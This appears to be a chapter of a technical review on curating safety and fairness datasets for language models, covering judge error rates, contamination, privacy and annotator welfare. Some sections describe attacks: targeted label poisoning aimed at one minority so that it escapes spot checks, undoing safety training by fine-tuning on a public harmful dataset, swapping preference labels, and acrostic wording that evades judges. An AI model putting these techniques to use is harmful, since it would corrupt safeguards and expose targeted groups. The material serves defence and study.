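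Paramkusham's study also shows how easily such a test can go wrong. The test counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I can't". An early version did not recognize curly apostrophes, so it missed many refusals and gave Llama an attack success rate of 70.2% after legal training, compared with 10.2% once the error was corrected.

### How many harmful responses a judge lets through

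Developers need to know how many harmful responses remain after a judge model has filtered the data. Suppose a share *h* of the responses is harmful, and the judge catches a share *c* of the harmful ones and passes a share *p* of the safe ones. The harmful share of the accepted set is then

$$\frac{h(1-c)}{h(1-c)+(1-h)\,p}$$

For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 responses are harmful. A judge that catches 90% of the harmful responses and passes 95% of the safe ones accepts 20 harmful and 760 safe responses, so about 2.6% of the accepted set is harmful. This share depends heavily on the starting mix. If half of the responses were harmful, as they may be for jailbreak prompts, the same judge would produce an accepted set that is about 9.5% harmful.

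The discarded responses also matter if the developer uses them as rejected responses in preference pairs. In the first example, the judge discards 180 harmful responses and 40 safe ones, so 18% of the rejected responses would train the model to avoid a safe answer.

A majority vote of three such judges does better if their errors are independent. The vote misses a harmful response only when at least two judges miss it, which has a probability of

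$$3\times 0.1^2\times 0.9+0.1^3=0.028$$

On average, between five and six of the 200 harmful responses pass, along with about 794 safe ones, so the harmful share falls to about 0.7%. But judges that share training data or blind spots make many of the same mistakes. If the three judges always agree on half of the responses and err independently on the rest, the harmful share is about 1.6%.

Accepting a response only if all three judges pass it would cut the harmful share to about 0.03% if the judges' errors are independent, but would also discard 14% of the safe responses. Many of these would probably be answers to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

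### How accurate judges are in practice

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared four judges with the majority labels of human raters on 596 responses. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) did the same for a hate speech judge on a larger dataset.

| Judge | Harmful responses caught | Flagged responses that were harmful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench's own classifier | 97.4% | 83.5% |
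| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 64.8% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.4% | 94.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 5.9% | 88.9% |
| Hate speech judge | 91.8% | 81.7% |

The 90% in the example is therefore realistic for a good judge but far too high for a small general-purpose model. Filtering the same 1,000 responses with Qwen2.5-7B would leave a set that is about 17% harmful, only slightly below the original 20%. Most responses it flags are harmful, so a developer who checked only those would think it was an excellent judge.

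Larger models can have the same bias toward leniency. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test based on human rights, Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they flagged answers that had none, while ChatGPT did the reverse. A safety filter also stopped one of the judges from rating many of the violating answers, and missing verdicts like these should never be counted as passes.

Accuracy also depends on the topic and the wording. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges recognize violence more reliably than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested seven judges on Chinese questions. Averaged across harm categories, every judge disagreed with the reference labels more often when the questions were reworded. When the harmful content was written as an acrostic, no judge caught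 more than 14% of it. Voting cannot fix a weakness that all the judges share. Even if their errors were independent, a majority of three judges that each caught 14% would catch only about 5%.

### Human spot checks

The only way to know how well a judge performs on a particular dataset is to compare its judgments with people's. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) checked a three-judge vote against human labels for 200 responses in each language and found about 94% agreement. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts reviewed 270 responses and agreed with the judge on 86.7% of them.

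That second study gives the judge's "false negative rate" as 9.6%, but this counts the harmful responses it missed as a share of all 270 responses. The published figures imply that about 194 responses were harmful and that the judge missed 26 of them, or 13%. It also wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe ones. The experts did not always agree, so some of the judge's apparent errors may be reasonable differences of opinion.

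A spot check has to be large enough to find rare errors. If 2.6% of the accepted responses are harmful, a random sample of 100 has a 7% chance of containing none. As a rule of thumb, if a sample of *n* responses contains no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/*n*. A developer who wants to rule out a rate above 1% therefore has to read about 300 responses. Accepted and discarded responses need separate samples because they contain different kinds of error. Each language, demographic group and type of attack also needs its own sample, because the overall error rate can be low even when the rate in one category is high.

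### Duplicates and contradictory refusals

Duplicates give some examples more weight than the developer intended. If a copy of a training example ends up in the test set, it also makes the results look better than they are. Exact copies are easy to find with software. Developers can find near-copies by comparing word sequences, as Saha and colleagues did to keep new adversarial prompts from repeating old ones, or by comparing embeddings, which also catches paraphrases.

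Filtering out near-copies can seriously damage trustworthiness data, because many of the most useful examples are deliberately near-identical. The two prompts in a counterfactual pair may differ by a single word, as may a question with a false premise and the version with a true one. Developers should give such prompts a shared family label and keep or remove each family as a whole. They can also use the label to keep a family from being split between the training and test data.

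Combining datasets often produces contradictory refusals, because each dataset follows its own policy. For example, one may contain an answer to a question about medication doses while another contains a refusal. If 7 of 10 copies of a prompt have an answer and 3 have a refusal, SFT loss is lowest when the model refuses 30% of the time, which follows neither policy. A developer can find these conflicts by grouping similar prompts and looking for groups that contain both answers and refusals. Someone then has to decide which response is right and regenerate the others. Ideally, a written policy guides that decision, since a majority vote would favor the largest dataset.

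Some contradictions are only apparent, because a harmless request should get a different response from the harmful one it resembles. The reviewer therefore has to read the prompts as well as the responses. A single response can also contradict itself. Jiang and colleagues noticed general examples in which a refusal was followed by compliance.

### Contamination

When the same benchmark supplies both training and test data, a high score may reflect memorization or familiarity with the format. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 test questions also appear in the training data, and the model answers 95% of these correctly but only 60% of the rest. Its score is 67%, but 60% is the better estimate of its accuracy on new questions.

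Contamination can take several forms:

- The training data contains the test question itself, perhaps reworded or translated.
- It contains another question from the same template, as when BBQ supplies both sides of the split.
- The test questions are new, but the same model wrote them from the same instructions or seed texts, as in GenderAlign's human ranking.
- A compilation contains the benchmark under another name. The 12,400 seed prompts of Self-MOA, for instance, came from seven existing datasets, so excluding one dataset by name would not necessarily exclude its prompts.

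Searching for shared word sequences catches only exact or slightly altered copies, so developers should also search by meaning and trace where each prompt came from. The best solution is to remove training examples that overlap with test questions. If that is no longer possible, developers can report the score with and without the overlapping questions. Neither measure helps when the training and test data share a template or an author, so at least one test should come from people who had no part in making the training data.

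If the same judge assigns both the labels and the test scores, as FactScore and ANAH-v2 did, learning the judge's mistakes can also raise the model's score. Testing the model with a different judge or human raters will show how much of the improvement is real.

### Deliberately corrupted labels

Datasets that accept contributions from the public or from many contractors are open to sabotage, and the effect of random errors is a poor guide to how much harm sabotage can do. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trains models to admit to false statements, and reversing 10% of the admissions at random weakened the effect of the training. In DPO, if a random 10% of the labels for a clear-cut kind of comparison are reversed, the loss is lowest at a margin of ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, so the model still prefers the right response.

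A saboteur can do more harm with fewer changes by concentrating them on one topic. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 preference pairs, of which 120 concern one religious minority, and someone reverses the labels on 100 of them. That makes 1% of all labels wrong, but 83% of the labels about that minority. A random spot check of 300 pairs would include only three or four about the minority, and the average scores of a model trained on the dataset would hardly change.

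Several precautions make this harder:

- Record who supplied each example and label, and limit how much any one contributor can add, especially on a single topic.
- Mix in items with known answers, and have a second, unconnected person label a sample of everyone's work.
- Compare the labels with a trusted judge's, topic by topic, and look for clusters of disagreement.
- Keep dated, read-only versions of the dataset, so that later changes are visible and reversible.
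- After training, test the model on narrow topics as well as on average.

Influence functions may help trace a known problem to particular records, but they need trusted examples of the right behavior. These precautions also catch honest mistakes, such as a rater misunderstanding the guidelines. But disagreement alone is not evidence of sabotage, and removing everyone who disagrees with the majority would also remove the minority views that some datasets are meant to collect.

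### What a dataset card should record

A dataset card is a document, published with a dataset, that explains its contents and how its developers made it. For trustworthiness data, it should record:

- the source and licence of each group of prompts
- which people or models wrote the responses, including model versions, instructions and sampling settings
- who or what assigned the labels, the guidelines and thresholds, and the measured error rates
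- the number of examples for each property, group, language and answer type, and how many each filter removed
- the refusal policy behind the labels, and its date
- known overlaps with benchmarks
- known gaps, intended uses, and a contact for corrections and removal requests

Much of this information is impossible to reconstruct later. For example, readers need the model versions to tell whether chosen and rejected responses came from different sources, and the filter counts to see whether a judge removed most of the examples about one group.

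### Consent and privacy

Conversations with real users provide the most realistic prompts, but people tell chatbots about their health, their families and their employers. Someone who agrees to let a company use a conversation to improve its service has not necessarily agreed to let it publish that conversation. Removing names and addresses is often not enough, because the remaining details may still identify the person. Developers should ask for specific consent and remove personal details before raters see the text. They should also offer a way to withdraw, although deleting a record does not change a model already trained on it.

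Raters also need protection. Publishing their individual ratings lets other researchers study disagreement, but a rare combination of age, gender, ethnicity and education can identify a person. A model that Orlikowski and colleagues trained identified raters this way. Using broader demographic categories or restricting access to the demographic details reduces this risk.

Gao and Yang (2026), in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, replace the private data with synthetic pairs. Their method groups similar preferences in the private data and learns a simple reward model for each group, adding random noise along the way. A language model then writes several responses to public prompts, and the reward models pick the best and worst of them. No private prompt or response appears in the result. The method satisfies a formal guarantee called differential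 privacy. For any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible results,

$$P[\mathcal{A}(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[\mathcal{A}(D')\in S]+\delta$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the method, and smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. With ε = 2, one record can make any result at most about 7.4 times as probable, apart from the small allowance δ.

When Gao and Yang trained Pythia-2.8B on their synthetic version of HH, its answers won 56.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o, compared with 37.0% after training on the real data. The gain probably came from better-written responses, so it doesn't show that the synthetic data preserved people's preferences more accurately. The privacy guarantee covers only single records, so someone who contributed many conversations gets weaker protection. Because the method discards groups with too few examples, it may also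 erase unusual preferences, which is a serious drawback for fairness data.

### Harm to annotators

Building robustness and fairness datasets requires people to read threats, slurs and descriptions of abuse, sometimes for hours. Recruiting members of a group to rate texts about that group gives better labels, but means they read most of the insults aimed at them. Developers should describe the material before people agree to the work, let them skip items or stop without losing pay, limit their time on the worst content, and provide access to counselling. A judge model can reduce exposure by labelling the clear cases, as long as people still check a sample of its labels.

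### Releasing harmful examples

Open datasets let other researchers find errors, repeat experiments and protect models whose developers cannot afford to make their own data. Many problems in this field were discovered only because outsiders could examine the data, as with the biased replies that Zhang and colleagues found in HH.

Safety datasets can also be used to undo safety training. Before testing Self-MOA, Saha and colleagues removed the safety training of four models by fine-tuning them on 15,582 harmful question-answer pairs from BeaverTails, a public dataset meant to make models safer. The models' general abilities hardly changed. Preference pairs are riskier in this way than demonstrations of refusals, because the rejected response is often a complete harmful answer, and anyone can swap the labels to train a model to prefer it.

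Researchers have made different choices about releasing harmful material. Saha and colleagues warn against releasing the attack-generating parts of their system without safeguards. Zahraei and colleagues published their documents, many of which make false or harmful claims, because they judged that leaving the problem unstudied would be worse. Publishing seems reasonable for false claims that are already widespread, but much less so for working instructions to cause serious harm.

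Developers can publish the dataset card, the benign prompts, the safe responses and most of the harmful prompts, and share the harmful responses only with researchers who explain what they need them for. Restricting access avoids handing attackers a ready-made training set, though a determined attacker can still generate similar text with an unaligned model. For the most dangerous topics, such as biological weapons, developers can withhold the prompts too and publish only their number and the test results.
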